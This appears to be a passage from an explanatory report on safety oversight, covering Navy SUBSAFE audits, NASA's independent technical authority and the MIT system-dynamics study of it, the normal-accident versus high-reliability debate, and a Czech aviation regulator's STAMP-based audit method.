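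When a submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official, with the other two groups in the room. Sullivan told Congress that any of the three could stop the process until the problem was resolved. The senior official then decides whether to certify the submarine. A joint NASA and Navy study (NASA, 2002) found that seven parties had to agree before an overhauled submarine could begin its final dockside rehearsal. They included the submarine itself, its squadron and the shipyard.

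The safety office was less separate from the submarine managers than the diagram suggests. The managers of new submarines reported to one senior post and the safety office to another, but at the time of NASA's study the same rear admiral held both. The managers of submarines already in service reported to the same post as the safety office. NASA still considered the office independent. An auditor would want to know what that admiral did when a submarine was late and his own safety staff objected.

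Officers above all three groups can also relax the rules. In 1967 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, allowed a shorter overhaul of the submarine Scorpion and deferred its SUBSAFE inspections. Cold War demands had made the Navy reluctant to keep submarines out of service. The Scorpion, which had never received SUBSAFE certification, sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Leveson acknowledges that the three-way structure works only because top managers support it.

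### Auditing a submarine and auditing an organisation

A certification audit examines one submarine, at the end of construction or a major overhaul, to decide whether it is fit for sea trials and then for unrestricted diving. The auditors check a planned sample of the SUBSAFE work and inspect some of the installed equipment. After an overhaul, they also pick at least three critical components, such as a valve in the emergency ballast system, and trace the history of each as far back as they can. They ask who installed it, who inspected the work, whether those people had the right training, and where the metal came from. NASA calls this a vertical audit. The team writes each violation on a card, and the shipyard must resolve certain violations before the dockside rehearsal. For shorter maintenance periods, the shipyard does the certification audit itself.

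A functional audit examines an organisation, such as a shipyard, a contractor, an engineering office or part of the fleet. The auditors review its policies and procedures and watch work in progress to judge whether it can reliably produce work that meets requirements. Norfolk Naval Shipyard's *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs* (2022) describes an annual functional audit, which the shipyard runs in odd years and NAVSEA runs in even years.

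Each kind of audit makes up for a weakness in the other. Certification auditors can examine only a sample, so their confidence in the rest depends on the shipyard working consistently, which functional audits test. But a shipyard with excellent procedures can still make a mistake on one submarine, and a certification audit of that submarine may catch it.

The Navy began auditing organisations at every level in 1986, after faults in SUBSAFE components had raised doubts about the quality of the work. NAVSEA had set up the independent safety office in 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 added urgency to a wider review. The reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success", and people were starting to treat standards as goals. Leveson explains that the Navy had been auditing individual submarines, the lowest level of the control structure, and had assumed that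 problems would not return after an audit. The new audits covered every level every two years, including headquarters, so that shipyard staff could assess the people who normally assessed them.

### Closing the loop

In a control structure, an audit is a feedback channel. It corrects a manager's process model, and it makes the system safer only if the manager then acts. This table shows the main channels for submarines in the Atlantic fleet:

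| Auditor | What they examine | How often | What the result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The submarine's squadron | The crew's checks on maintenance | Periodically | The crew must correct urgent faults before the submarine next sails |
| Submarine Force Atlantic | The squadron's audits and records | Yearly, at most 18 months apart | The squadron must correct its own oversight |
| NAVSEA's safety office | Shipyards, contractors and fleet organisations | About every two years | The organisation keeps or loses permission to do SUBSAFE work |
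| NAVSEA's safety office | Headquarters programme offices | Recently in 2024 and 2025 | Managers must report a correction for each recommendation |
| A team led by NAVSEA's safety office | One submarine | After construction or a major overhaul | The submarine may sail, or must wait |

The newest evidence on whether people act on the findings comes from *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026), by the Department of War Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog. It covers three Virginia-class attack submarines. In June 2023 a squadron rated the SUBSAFE programme aboard one of them, the USS New Hampshire, below standards and reported six deficiencies, two of them urgent. The crew looked for the root causes and reported its corrections on time, within 15 days for the urgent deficiencies and 60 for the rest. The 2024 and 2025 audits of a headquarters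 office produced 15 recommendations, and by April 2026 the office had dealt with 14. The last concerned its failure to keep certain records properly, which matters because the programme relies heavily on records.

Bhopal lacked this kind of follow-up. The Inspector General concluded that the oversight was effective and made no recommendations, but its evaluation mostly checked that audits had taken place and that people had responded to them. It examined only four completed maintenance packages, from two of the submarines. All six audits of squadrons it read gave satisfactory ratings in every category, which could mean that the squadrons were doing well or that the auditors were lenient. Re-inspecting some of the work the squadrons had approved would help show which.

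Audits a year or two apart cannot catch new problems quickly, so the Navy also requires an initial report to headquarters within 24 hours of any significant breach. NASA found that staff at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine held about 140 meetings a year to work out why non-nuclear jobs had gone wrong. Managers could not use the results to discipline workers, but they could discipline them for failing to report a mistake.

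### Auditors who help

A typical NAVSEA audit team has 20 to 30 members. About 80 per cent come from SUBSAFE organisations around the country and the rest from headquarters. Functional auditors need at least two years' experience in the area under audit and must have taken part in two earlier audits. Certification auditors need three years in the programme, special training, two internal audits and then two NAVSEA audits as a trainee.

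The auditors may report only a clear violation of a requirement or a possible "operational improvement". They discuss each problem with the people being audited as soon as they find it, try to understand it fully and help look for solutions. Both sides try to settle disagreements before the audit ends. The aim is to make submarines safer, and auditors do not grade or blame individuals. The auditors also take what they learn back to their own shipyards.

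This closely resembles Leveson's participatory audit, but SUBSAFE avoids some of its weaknesses. The auditors mostly come from other sites, and the office leading them can delay a submarine regardless of its relations with the shipyard. Auditors who help with solutions may still be reluctant to criticise a remedy they suggested. The Navy could reduce this risk by sending different people to the next audit.

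Under the audit rules, auditors start by assuming that the organisation complies, and then try to confirm it. This can lead to the confirmation bias that Leveson criticises in safety cases. The vertical audits give some protection, because auditors who must trace a valve's records back to the metal it was made from will notice a missing record whatever they expected to find. They are less likely to notice that a record is false if it is complete.

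### False evidence from suppliers

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, produced such records for 32 years. The foundry, owned by Bradken since 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-strength steel castings for submarine hulls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022), the foundry's director of metallurgy falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel, about half of what it cast for the Navy. The fraud came to light in May 2017, when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. It affected 30 submarines, and the Navy spent nearly $14 million assessing the parts and the risk. The director was sentenced to 30 months in prison.

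In STAMP's terms, this was false feedback, like the gauge stuck at 6 bar. NASA's list of questions for a vertical audit includes where to find the toughness data for a batch of metal. An auditor who asked that about one of these castings would have received a signed result that met the standard. The fraud had been going on for well over a decade when NASA praised the Navy's checks on suppliers in 2002.

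Objective quality evidence must by definition be verifiable, but nobody independent has to have verified it. The Navy could have had another laboratory retest a few randomly chosen castings. If half the castings were substandard and each retest gave the right answer, ten retests would have missed the problem about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰). Toughness tests destroy the sample, so the foundry would have had to supply extra metal from each batch, but that would have cost far less than assessing 30 submarines afterwards.

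In a later case, Newport News Shipbuilding, one of the two companies that build American nuclear submarines, announced in September 2024 that some of its welders had knowingly broken welding procedures. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that other shipbuilders had discovered the faulty welds. Janes quotes the company's initial estimate that fewer than two dozen welders were involved. *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) lists an aircraft carrier and two new submarines among the affected vessels. The Navy had commissioned one of the submarines, the New Jersey, less than two weeks before the announcement.

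NAVSEA judged that these welds were not on parts that affect the ships' safety, so this case is weaker evidence against SUBSAFE than the foundry case. But in both cases someone close to the work noticed the problem, which suggests that protecting people who report a colleague matters at least as much as adding another audit.

### What the loss record shows

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. Leveson counts 15 losses and Sullivan counts 16. Since then the Navy has lost only the Scorpion, which was not certified. Leveson calls the programme "remarkably successful" by any measure.

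Her own list of losses shows that the rate had dropped before SUBSAFE existed. Twelve of the 15 submarines sank in the 30 years to 1944, and the other three sank over the next 19 years, about one every six years. If losses had continued at random at that lower rate, the Navy could have expected about eight in the 48 years after 1963. The chance of none would have been about one in 3,000, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

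But the rate might have kept falling without SUBSAFE. After 1963 the Navy also had newer submarines and more experience with nuclear power. If such improvements alone had cut the rate to one loss every 25 years, the chance of no losses in 50 years would have been about one in seven. The fleet is small and losses are rare, so the record cannot separate the effect of SUBSAFE from that of the other improvements. Neither Leveson nor Sullivan gives losses per submarine or per year at sea, which would account for changes in fleet size.

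The two figures also measure different things. The earlier one includes every loss outside combat, even collisions such as the one that sank the Stickleback in 1958, while the later one covers only certified submarines. The Scorpion was uncertified when it sank, but it is a poor control case for SUBSAFE. Leveson reports that one of its own torpedoes most likely exploded inside it, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

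The Tacoma fraud further complicates the record because some submarines were in service with steel that had failed the Navy's tests. Their survival therefore cannot show that they met every requirement. They may have survived because their designs had generous margins, or because nothing put the worst castings under enough strain to make them fail.

The most direct evidence for SUBSAFE's effectiveness comes from an accident in January 2005, when the USS San Francisco ran into an underwater mountain. The collision killed one sailor and severely damaged the bow, but the pressure hull held, the emergency ballast system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE exists to make that kind of recovery possible. This is only one case, though, and no one can know how the submarine would have fared without the programme.

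### What depends on being the Navy

Leveson argues that most of SUBSAFE's features could work in private industry, and she sees organisational goals as the main difference. Many of the about 40,000 people who take part work for private contractors. But their customer, the Navy, writes the requirements, pays for the submarine, operates it and can refuse to accept it. NASA summed up the arrangement as "no certification, no submarine". It also noted that the Navy tells contractors how to meet critical safety requirements as well as what to achieve. Few regulators have that much control over a company, and a company's own safety office depends on managers who also want to sell the product.

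Many of the designers, shipyard workers and senior managers also have a personal stake in a submarine's safety because they go on sea trials. In annual training, headquarters staff watch a film about the Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Another organisation could copy the training but would struggle to reproduce the experience of being aboard.

SUBSAFE also benefits from technology that changes slowly. Each new class of submarine inherits much of its specification from earlier ones, so auditors can compare the work with requirements that engineers have refined over decades. Computerised steering challenged this arrangement, and in 2002 NASA described the Navy's controls on the Virginia class's steering software as still evolving. The Navy now has a separate programme for such systems, with its own auditors. Unlike a weld record, which can show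 that a joint is sound, a software test may show only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be unsafe. Auditing would be harder still at an AI company, whose products can change within months.

SUBSAFE's narrow focus on flooding is easier for other organisations to copy. Everybody agrees on what flooding is, and engineers can list the parts that prevent it. An organisation with many hazards could apply the same rigour to the worst one, but it would need other controls for the rest. SUBSAFE, for example, could help the San Francisco survive its collision but was never meant to prevent it.

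Vertical audits, visiting auditors from other sites and regular audits of headquarters depend much less on the Navy's special position. A hospital group or a chemical company could adopt all three. Giving reviewers the power to stop work is harder, as NASA found when it tried to set up a similar independent authority. The reviewers also need enough expertise to challenge the engineers, and even the Navy has found that hard to maintain. In 1998 NAVSEA began replacing an ageing workforce and hired more than 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of only 300. Five years later Sullivan told Congress he still doubted whether NAVSEA, with further cuts, could adequately oversee submarine construction and maintenance in the near future.

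## NASA's attempt at independent safety oversight

NASA tried to copy the Navy's separation of powers after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, insulating foam from the external fuel tank had made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas on re-entry. Foam had been coming off the tank for two decades, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

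According to Leveson, one cause that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified was that the shuttle's safety staff were not independent of the programme manager whose decisions they were supposed to check. The board traced this weakness to the early 1960s, when the human space flight programme funded NASA's reliability office. The journalist Graham Warwick quotes one board member as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board recommended an independent authority that would control all technical requirements and decide on every waiver (permission to fly without meeting a requirement).

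SpaceNews reported that NASA's Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called this one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations. Under the plan, NASA's Chief Engineer became the Independent Technical Authority and delegated much of the work by issuing "warrants" to respected experts. Some warrant holders covered one system, such as the shuttle orbiter, and others covered one engineering discipline across the agency. Engineers known as trusted agents gathered information for them. Warrant holders did not report to programme managers, and a headquarters fund paid for their work.

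In 2005, before the arrangement had settled, NASA asked Leveson's group at MIT to help assess it. The group treated the authority as a system with hazards of its own. An oversight body can approve something dangerous, or become so slow or unpopular that people stop listening to it.

### From one hazard to named posts

The analysts used STPA, which had rarely been applied to management. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) defines the hazard as "poor engineering and management decision-making leading to an accident". This is vaguer than a hazard for a machine. An engineer can measure whether the pressure in a vessel has passed 10 bar, but people may recognise a poor decision only after the accident.

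The requirements make the hazard more concrete. Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, list four:

- safety must come first in technical decisions
- highly qualified experts must make those decisions, with broad participation from the workforce
- good safety analyses must be available from the earliest design work onwards
- staff must be able to raise technical concerns and have them resolved

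The analysts divided these into 18 detailed requirements. One, for example, is that technical decisions about safety must be independent of cost and schedule.

Next they drew the control structure as NASA had designed it, recording each post's responsibilities and the feedback it needed. They then matched every requirement to the posts that would carry it out. This table shows the result for the requirement that NASA maintain and enforce up-to-date safety standards:

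| Post | Part of the job |
|---|---|
| Chief Engineer | Develops and maintains technical standards and policy |
| Discipline warrant holders | Propose priorities and approve new standards in their field |
| Trusted agents | Represent the warrant holders on standards committees |
| Technical Standards Program | Consults the warrant holders when standards change |
| Headquarters safety office | Develops standards for safety processes, such as hazard analysis |

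The plan left some of the analysts' requirements without anyone responsible for them. The analysts had required an appeals channel for complaints about the authority itself, but every route for raising a technical concern went through the warrant holders, so an engineer who thought a warrant holder was careless had no defined way to say so. The plan also named nobody to ensure that engineers and managers learned to use hazard analyses in their decisions.

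When several positions share responsibility for a requirement, their work may overlap or conflict. Some technical standards were moving from the headquarters safety office to the new authority, but the plan was unclear about which ones. The two bodies could issue conflicting standards, or each could leave a job to the other, as the departments did at Leplat's steelworks. It was also unclear who would do the safety engineering that offices at NASA's centres had previously done.

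This matching is the most reliable part of the study, because anyone with the plan and the requirements can repeat it. But the analysts wrote the requirements themselves, and they checked a plan rather than observing people at work. Engineers with a complaint might have been able to call a sympathetic director even if the plan gave them no formal channel, and a duty that the plan assigned clearly might not have been carried out.

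### About 250 risks

To find the remaining risks, the analysts adapted STPA's four types of unsafe control action to decisions. The authority might approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, decide too slowly, or decide well but have no effect on the spacecraft. Forbidding something safe counts as a risk because an authority that seems needlessly cautious loses the support it depends on.

The analysts applied these types to each responsibility. A system warrant holder, for example, had to rule on requests for waivers. The warrant holder might approve an unsafe waiver, or approve so many that waivers became routine. Reviews might also take so long that engineers began to work around the warrant holder. For each risk, the analysts could then look for causes, such as poor information, too little time or pressure from the programme.

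This produced about 250 risks, which the analysts sorted into three groups. NASA needed to check the immediate concerns in its first assessment, including whether people across the agency supported the authority. Longer-term concerns, such as whether good successors would want the warrant holders' jobs, could wait. NASA could handle the rest through ordinary processes such as inspections.

NASA's own experts had identified about 100 risks through interviews and meetings. According to Leveson, her group's list of 250 risks included all of them, although the group had worked without knowing NASA's results. She acknowledges that NASA may have considered and discarded the additional risks. Her group also looked at more of the control structure, including Congress and the White House, and many of the risks it listed were closely related. The comparison shows that the method is thorough, but the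 difference between the totals does not measure how many important risks NASA missed.

### Simulating the authority

The control structure showed the authority at only one point in time. To study how the authority might change over the years, the group used system dynamics, a simulation method that Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s. Leveson had already combined it with STPA in a study of Ontario's public water system (*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, 2004).

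A system dynamics model tracks quantities that build up or drain away, and uses the current values of the others to calculate how fast each one changes. The group's introductory example is news spreading among 100 people. The number who hear it each month equals the number who know it times the number who do not, divided by 100. When one person knows, the news reaches about one more person a month (1 × 99 ÷ 100). When 50 know, it reaches 25 a month (50 × 50 ÷ 100). This is a reinforcing loop, in which growth causes more growth. The spread later slows because few people are left to tell, an effect called a balancing loop.

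In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture*, Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) modelled the shuttle programme as nine linked parts, including launch rate, safety resources and the ageing of the shuttles. In the model, successful launches raise managers' expectations, which increases the pressure to launch more often. Success also makes flying look safe, so managers move resources away from safety work and the programme drifts towards an accident. For the 2005 study, the group added the new authority to the model, including its workload, resources and credibility.

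One loop in the model concerns the authority's investigations. In an invented example, 18 new safety problems arise each month and the staff can investigate 20 properly, so they solve each one for good and the backlog doesn't grow. Then one bad month brings 30 problems. The staff rush, and half the problems come back. The next month they face 33 problems, 15 old and 18 new, so they rush again. The monthly total levels off near 36, even though new problems are again arriving at the usual rate of 18 a month. The bad month has pushed the authority past a tipping point, and it needs more staff to recover.

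An oversight body's credibility can reinforce itself in a similar way. Good engineers want to join a body that others respect, and their work earns it more respect. Once it loses that respect, good engineers stay away and its decisions get worse.

### What the simulations can support

The group ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the authority's characteristics by up to 30 per cent either way. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority quickly became effective, declined slowly as people grew complacent, and then levelled off with risk still low. In the rest, its effectiveness rose briefly and then collapsed, usually because it had too few resources or too little support. In these runs, accidents became frequent, and the authority's overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

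The share of successful runs depends on where the analysts set the starting values, so it does not show that the real authority had a 75 per cent chance of success. In a simplified example, success requires a resource level of at least 85. If the starting value is 100, the runs range evenly from 70 to 130, and 75 per cent succeed. If the starting value is 90, they range evenly from 63 to 117, and only 59 per cent succeed.

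The group estimated those starting values from Leveson's long association with NASA, interviews, accident reports, books and some magazine articles. Experts reviewed the parts of the model, and the group checked that each behaved sensibly, but it left fuller validation for later. In an earlier simulation, the authority had reduced risk, but the group had assumed that the authority would have highly regarded staff, more power and unbiased reviews. That result shows that a successful authority could reduce risk, but it does not show whether NASA would create one.

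The timing in the model is even less reliable. Each run simulated 1,000 months, about 83 years, while the real shuttles flew for 30. The 2005 paper describes a serious accident at around month 850 of a successful run and links it to ageing equipment. According to the 2007 report, the analysts inserted an accident near the end of the runs, so the model did not predict it.

Leveson's group called its work risk analysis, as distinct from calculating how likely an accident is. The model is useful for that purpose because it shows how an authority that starts well could still collapse, and why adding resources after an accident may come too late. These are good reasons to monitor the authority's workload and reputation from the start, but the model cannot be used to calculate how many staff NASA should hire.

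Better data would help researchers build and check simulations of NASA. For a later study of the agency's exploration programme, Dulac and colleagues interviewed 44 NASA employees while building their model. In that simulation, enforcing deadlines aggressively shortened development by less than 2 per cent and made the finished system much less safe. NASA could compare the effect on development time with its records of past projects.

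### Which warning signs to watch

The group also used the model to choose leading indicators. In the simulations, the number of outstanding waivers rose sharply only after risk had increased, although it had seemed an obvious candidate. The number of problems under investigation responded sooner, but it rose at the same time as risk, so it gives less warning than the term "leading indicator" suggests. A low number can also mislead, because problems may not be reaching the warrant holders. The group therefore suggested comparing this count with NASA's separate database of reported problems.

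The most promising indicator was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers. Staff know which jobs carry prestige, so a fall in good applicants could show that the authority was losing influence before the accident record did. NASA could track this through job applications and turnover. Nobody had tested the indicators on the real organisation, and the group said that doing so would require more work.

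One of its most useful findings, which hardly depends on simulation, is that NASA had protected the warrant holders from programme budgets and schedules but not the trusted agents, who also worked on the projects. Staff outside the authority produced the safety analyses on which its decisions depended. Even a fully independent warrant holder could therefore receive information from people under pressure to launch.

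### What NASA did with the authority

NASA soon replaced the arrangement the group had studied. Michael Griffin became Administrator in April 2005 and by June was replacing the heads of NASA's main directorates, according to Government Executive's *NASA chief reassigns, replaces executives* (2005). Harwood's *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (2005) reported that in August seven of the 26 members of a panel reviewing the shuttle's return to flight criticised NASA's leadership and a decline in engineering rigour. By 2006, Griffin and the Chief Engineer were moving technical authority from the warrant holders to NASA's existing engineering departments.

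NASA kept the idea of independent authority. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* describes three separate authorities, for engineering, safety and health. They receive their powers from the Administrator, mostly through NASA's centres, and are not funded by the projects they check. Their rulings on waivers of their own requirements are binding unless a higher level overturns them. On other decisions they can record a dissent and appeal, but a project manager may usually go ahead "at risk" during the appeal, after informing the next level up.

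This change spreads decisions among more people, which could ease the bottleneck seen in the simulations, though there is no evidence that NASA made it for that reason. The change does not remove the weakness that the MIT group found in the trusted agents' position. Engineers paid by the project cannot hold technical authority, but they still do the detailed analysis that the authority relies on.

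A dispute in 2006 tested the new arrangement. Programme managers wanted to launch the second shuttle flight after Columbia, but the engineering and safety side appealed because foam might still break off parts of the tank. The appeal went up to Griffin, who decided to launch, and the crew returned safely. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), he argues that the process worked well because such a large decision deserved top management's attention. He has a point, since engineers who wanted photographs of the damaged wing during Columbia's last flight never got their request to top management. But those who objected in 2006 could only appeal, whereas any of the three groups in SUBSAFE could halt certification.

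The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reforms made it safer. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in loss, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about two in three ((111 ÷ 113)²²).

NASA continued to make poor decisions after the shuttle program. In 2026 it replaced two senior spaceflight leaders after reviews criticised its decisions about a 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*. The Starliner crew returned safely on a different spacecraft.

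### Are such accidents inevitable?

NASA had also reformed its safety organisation after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, and those reforms slowly eroded. This would not have surprised the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island accident that some systems are bound to have accidents. In these systems, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand (interactive complexity), and trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in (tight coupling). Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" and concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

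Perrow also warned that safeguards add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The MIT group's own list of about 250 ways a new safeguard could go wrong gives him some support.

The high-reliability school, which includes Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. Its members studied air traffic control, electricity grids and aircraft carriers. They attributed this record to agreement on safety as a goal, a shared culture that lets people make decisions on the spot, constant learning from incidents, and plenty of backup.

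*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) rejects both positions. It argues that Perrow identified the right dangers but considered only one remedy, redundancy. Redundancy does add complexity, but engineers can also remove a hazard, use a safer material or loosen the links between parts. They don't have to foresee every accident, since lifeboats can save passengers whatever sinks the ship.

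They object that the high-reliability school studied easier systems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. NASA was flying a shuttle it did not fully understand, with more than 3,000 waivers in force, under pressure to finish a space station. Its staff could do their jobs reliably and still make the shuttle less safe if those jobs were mainly about meeting the schedule.

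They also criticise Roberts's definition, under which an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. An organisation that could fail at any second has 86,400 chances to fail each day, so it could have an accident every day and still meet the definition.

The high-reliability researchers have a good answer on coupling. People created the slack in air traffic control and have to defend it every day against pressure to fit in more flights, and how they do so is worth studying. Leveson and her co-authors also overstate the school's position when they say it requires perfect knowledge. The passage they quote refers to "nearly full knowledge" and to staff who fear becoming overconfident. The school's advice resembles the MIT group's own requirements for NASA, which called for expert decisions and broad participation. Still, the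 high-reliability studies give little guidance on what to do when experts do not understand the technology.

Perrow's best answer is that organisations often will not choose the simpler design. Leveson and her co-authors accept that people build tightly coupled systems because such systems are efficient and can do more. A safer design is of little use if nobody is willing to give up those benefits.

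NASA's response to the foam hazard gives both sides some support. Its newer crew capsules ride on top of the rocket, where foam falling from the tanks below cannot hit them. This removes the hazard without adding a safeguard or reviewer, as Leveson recommends. But NASA kept flying the shuttle for eight years after the Columbia accident, with the crew still beside the tank, because it wanted to finish the space station.

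## How aviation and nuclear regulators use the method

Unlike the US Navy and NASA, which check vehicles they own, civil aviation authorities and nuclear regulators oversee companies they do not run, and they have too few inspectors to look at everything. Their inspectors mostly check whether each company follows the rules, and rely on experience to decide where else to look. A team in Prague has worked out in detail how an aviation authority could use STAMP to make that decision.

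### Modelling the airport and its regulator

Lališ, Grötschelová and Stojić (2023), of the Czech Technical University, developed their procedure with the Czech Civil Aviation Authority. They published it as *Metodika pro využití teorie modelu STAMP v prostředí dozorových orgánů*, and in English as *Methodology for using the theory of STAMP safety model*. They start from the premise that a company can meet every requirement and still be unsafe.

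The procedure can begin with the regulator itself, because a regulator that loses control of the companies it oversees can contribute to an accident. An analyst reads the regulator's internal rules, highlights each activity and the person responsible for it, and draws a process map, a flow chart of who does what and in what order. In one example, an employee who suspects a safety problem reports it to the head of the unit, who assesses it, takes action and informs other authorities that it may affect. The head also passes the problem to senior managers if it is too serious or too specialised to settle in the unit. If a step on the chart has no name beside it, the written rules usually don't assign it to anyone.

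The analyst then uses the process map to draw a STAMP control structure, in which the head's instructions become control actions, the employee's report becomes feedback, and contact between units of equal rank becomes coordination. The two diagrams reveal different faults. For example, a process map might show that nobody is required to inform other authorities, while a control structure might show that the head of the unit orders a remedy but never hears whether it worked.

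Next, the inspectors model the companies. They can use the regulations to draw a general control structure for a type of company, such as maintenance firms, or use one company's certification documents to draw a specific one. They list each controller's responsibilities, authority, accountability and coordination in a table and check the table against the diagram. They then complete the remaining steps of STPA and write down the assumptions that must always hold.

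Lališ and colleagues overstate what STPA can do when they claim that it can predict "all possible safety issues" from a description of a system's design, without past safety data or deep knowledge of the company. A model drawn from documents repeats their mistakes. At Moerdijk, for example, the designers' documents gave the wrong nitrogen flow. A model drawn from a regulation may also leave out any control that the regulation's drafters forgot. Inspectors have a chance to find such errors when they discuss technical details with the company during an audit, but they need to know enough to ask about them.

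### From incident reports to audit questions

European law requires aviation companies to report certain incidents. Authorities already sort these reports by type of event. The Czech procedure also records the hazard, the controllers involved and the assumptions that proved false.

In one example, a fire broke out at an airport's main transformer station at 19:28. Cutting the power to fight the fire switched off the lights on an apron, where aircraft park. Full power returned at 19:51. The sample record lists two violated assumptions: that the airport's infrastructure is secure against outside influences such as weather, and that it provides the service required of it. In a sample summary for one organisation, the first assumption failed 19 times and the second 12 times. The assumption that staff would have a manageable workload failed three times.

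Sorting reports this way can connect incidents that look unrelated. A power cut, a flooded taxiway and a faulty landing light might all count against the second assumption, which would give an inspector a reason to examine how the airport maintains its equipment. But the totals depend on how officials classify each incident. Another official might not have counted a fire in the airport's own transformer as an outside influence. The record also lists the fire service as the responsible controller, although the designer of the power supply could better explain why the apron lights went out. The totals also depend on what gets reported, so a zero may mean either that an assumption holds or that nobody reports its failures.

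The inspectors use these totals to decide which parts of a company to audit. They then turn loss scenarios into questions. The examples below concern aeronautical data, such as the runway and obstacle measurements that airports supply for charts.

| Loss scenario | What must hold | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| The airport does not define quality requirements for its data because it lacks staff | The airport has enough staff | Does the airport have enough staff to define the requirements? |
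| The airport does not assess risks to the protection of its data because it does not know that it must | The airport knows about this duty | Does it have the documents it needs, and how do its procedures work in practice? |
| The airport introduces its monitoring procedures after data collection has begun because they needed a late change | The airport makes all changes before the planned start | Does it allow enough time, and how does it handle late changes and tell staff about them? |

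In an ordinary compliance audit, an inspector asks whether the airport has defined its data requirements. Under the Czech procedure, the inspector also asks about conditions that could prevent the airport from defining them, and so may find a problem before the airport breaks a rule. The inspector records each answer and marks the item as implemented, partly implemented or not implemented, so that inspectors can check for improvement at the next audit.

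The questions still need work. A manager can just answer yes to the first one, so an inspector would learn more by asking how many posts are vacant and which data tasks the airport finished late. The second scenario is about people who do not know their duty, but the question is whether they have the documents, which they may not have read. Lališ and colleagues leave the final wording to the auditor and advise against fully automating it. The auditor's experience still matters, but the reasoning behind each question is now written down, so a colleague can challenge it.

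*Performance Based Audit Checklists Using Systemic Approach To Safety* (2024), a paper from the same project, reports that the researchers tested the questions with the Czech authority during a full-scale audit. They concluded that the approach was a promising way to make judgements of a company's actual safety performance less subjective. One audit can show that inspectors can use such questions, but not that the questions reveal more problems than an experienced inspector would find without them. Testing that would require two teams to audit the same airport separately, one with the new questions and one without, and compare the problems they found.

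### Signs that an assumption has failed

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) had earlier proposed a similar way of tracking assumptions. It argues that industry has spent decades looking for a few general warning signs, such as maintenance backlogs or small leaks, with little success. A general measure can easily miss the main danger at a particular site. At Moerdijk, for example, the number of leaks was falling while nobody examined the belief that the catalyst was harmless. Leveson therefore derives leading indicators from the assumptions behind each system's safety controls.

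The STPA handbook explains the procedure, which adapts a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s. Engineers assume that their model of the system is correct, that others will build and operate the system as the engineers expect, and that later changes will not make either assumption false. For each important assumption, they record how and when someone will check it and what to do if it proves false. Some checks happen regularly, while others follow a "signpost", an event such as the arrival of a new type of aircraft. Leveson wants people to agree on the response in advance, because they tend to explain away bad news that conflicts with their other goals.

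The handbook discusses a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The following example uses its account of the collision avoidance system, but the checks and deadlines are illustrative:

1. The loss is a mid-air collision. The hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum safe distance.
2. A pilot can receive instructions from an air traffic controller on the ground and from a collision avoidance computer on board. The designers had no practical way to show the controller what the computer had advised. They therefore decided that the pilot should follow the computer at once while the co-pilot told the controller by radio.
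3. The unsafe control action is that the pilot follows the controller when the computer has advised the opposite.
4. The designers assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow the computer.
5. One sign that this assumption is failing is a training syllabus that does not cover conflicting instructions. Another is a flight recording in which a pilot moved against the computer's advice.
6. The regulator's inspector reads the syllabus and watches a simulator session every year, and again whenever the airline changes its training provider. The airline's safety manager checks the flight data after every alert.
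7. If either finds a problem, the airline must retrain its crews within 30 days. The inspector then watches another simulator session and restricts the airline's flights if the crews still respond wrongly.

For a long time before the collision, the airline had not trained its pilots this way, and apparently nobody was checking. The designers had also assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, but the Swiss centre handling the aircraft had for some time had only one working at night. Checking either assumption could have given a warning.

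In step 5, missing training is a more useful sign than wrong responses in the flight data. If an airline has ten alerts a year and its pilots go against the computer in 5 per cent of them, the flight data would show no wrong response in about 60 per cent of years (0.95¹⁰). An inspector who read the syllabus could discover the missing training on the first visit.

Choosing the right assumptions is easy after an accident, but beforehand an analyst may have hundreds to choose from. Leveson answers that good design can enforce many of them, and that signposts reduce how often people need to check the rest. She documented the collision avoidance system's assumptions by herself, in her spare time, over a few months. But she had already helped to certify the system, so someone new to it would probably need much longer.

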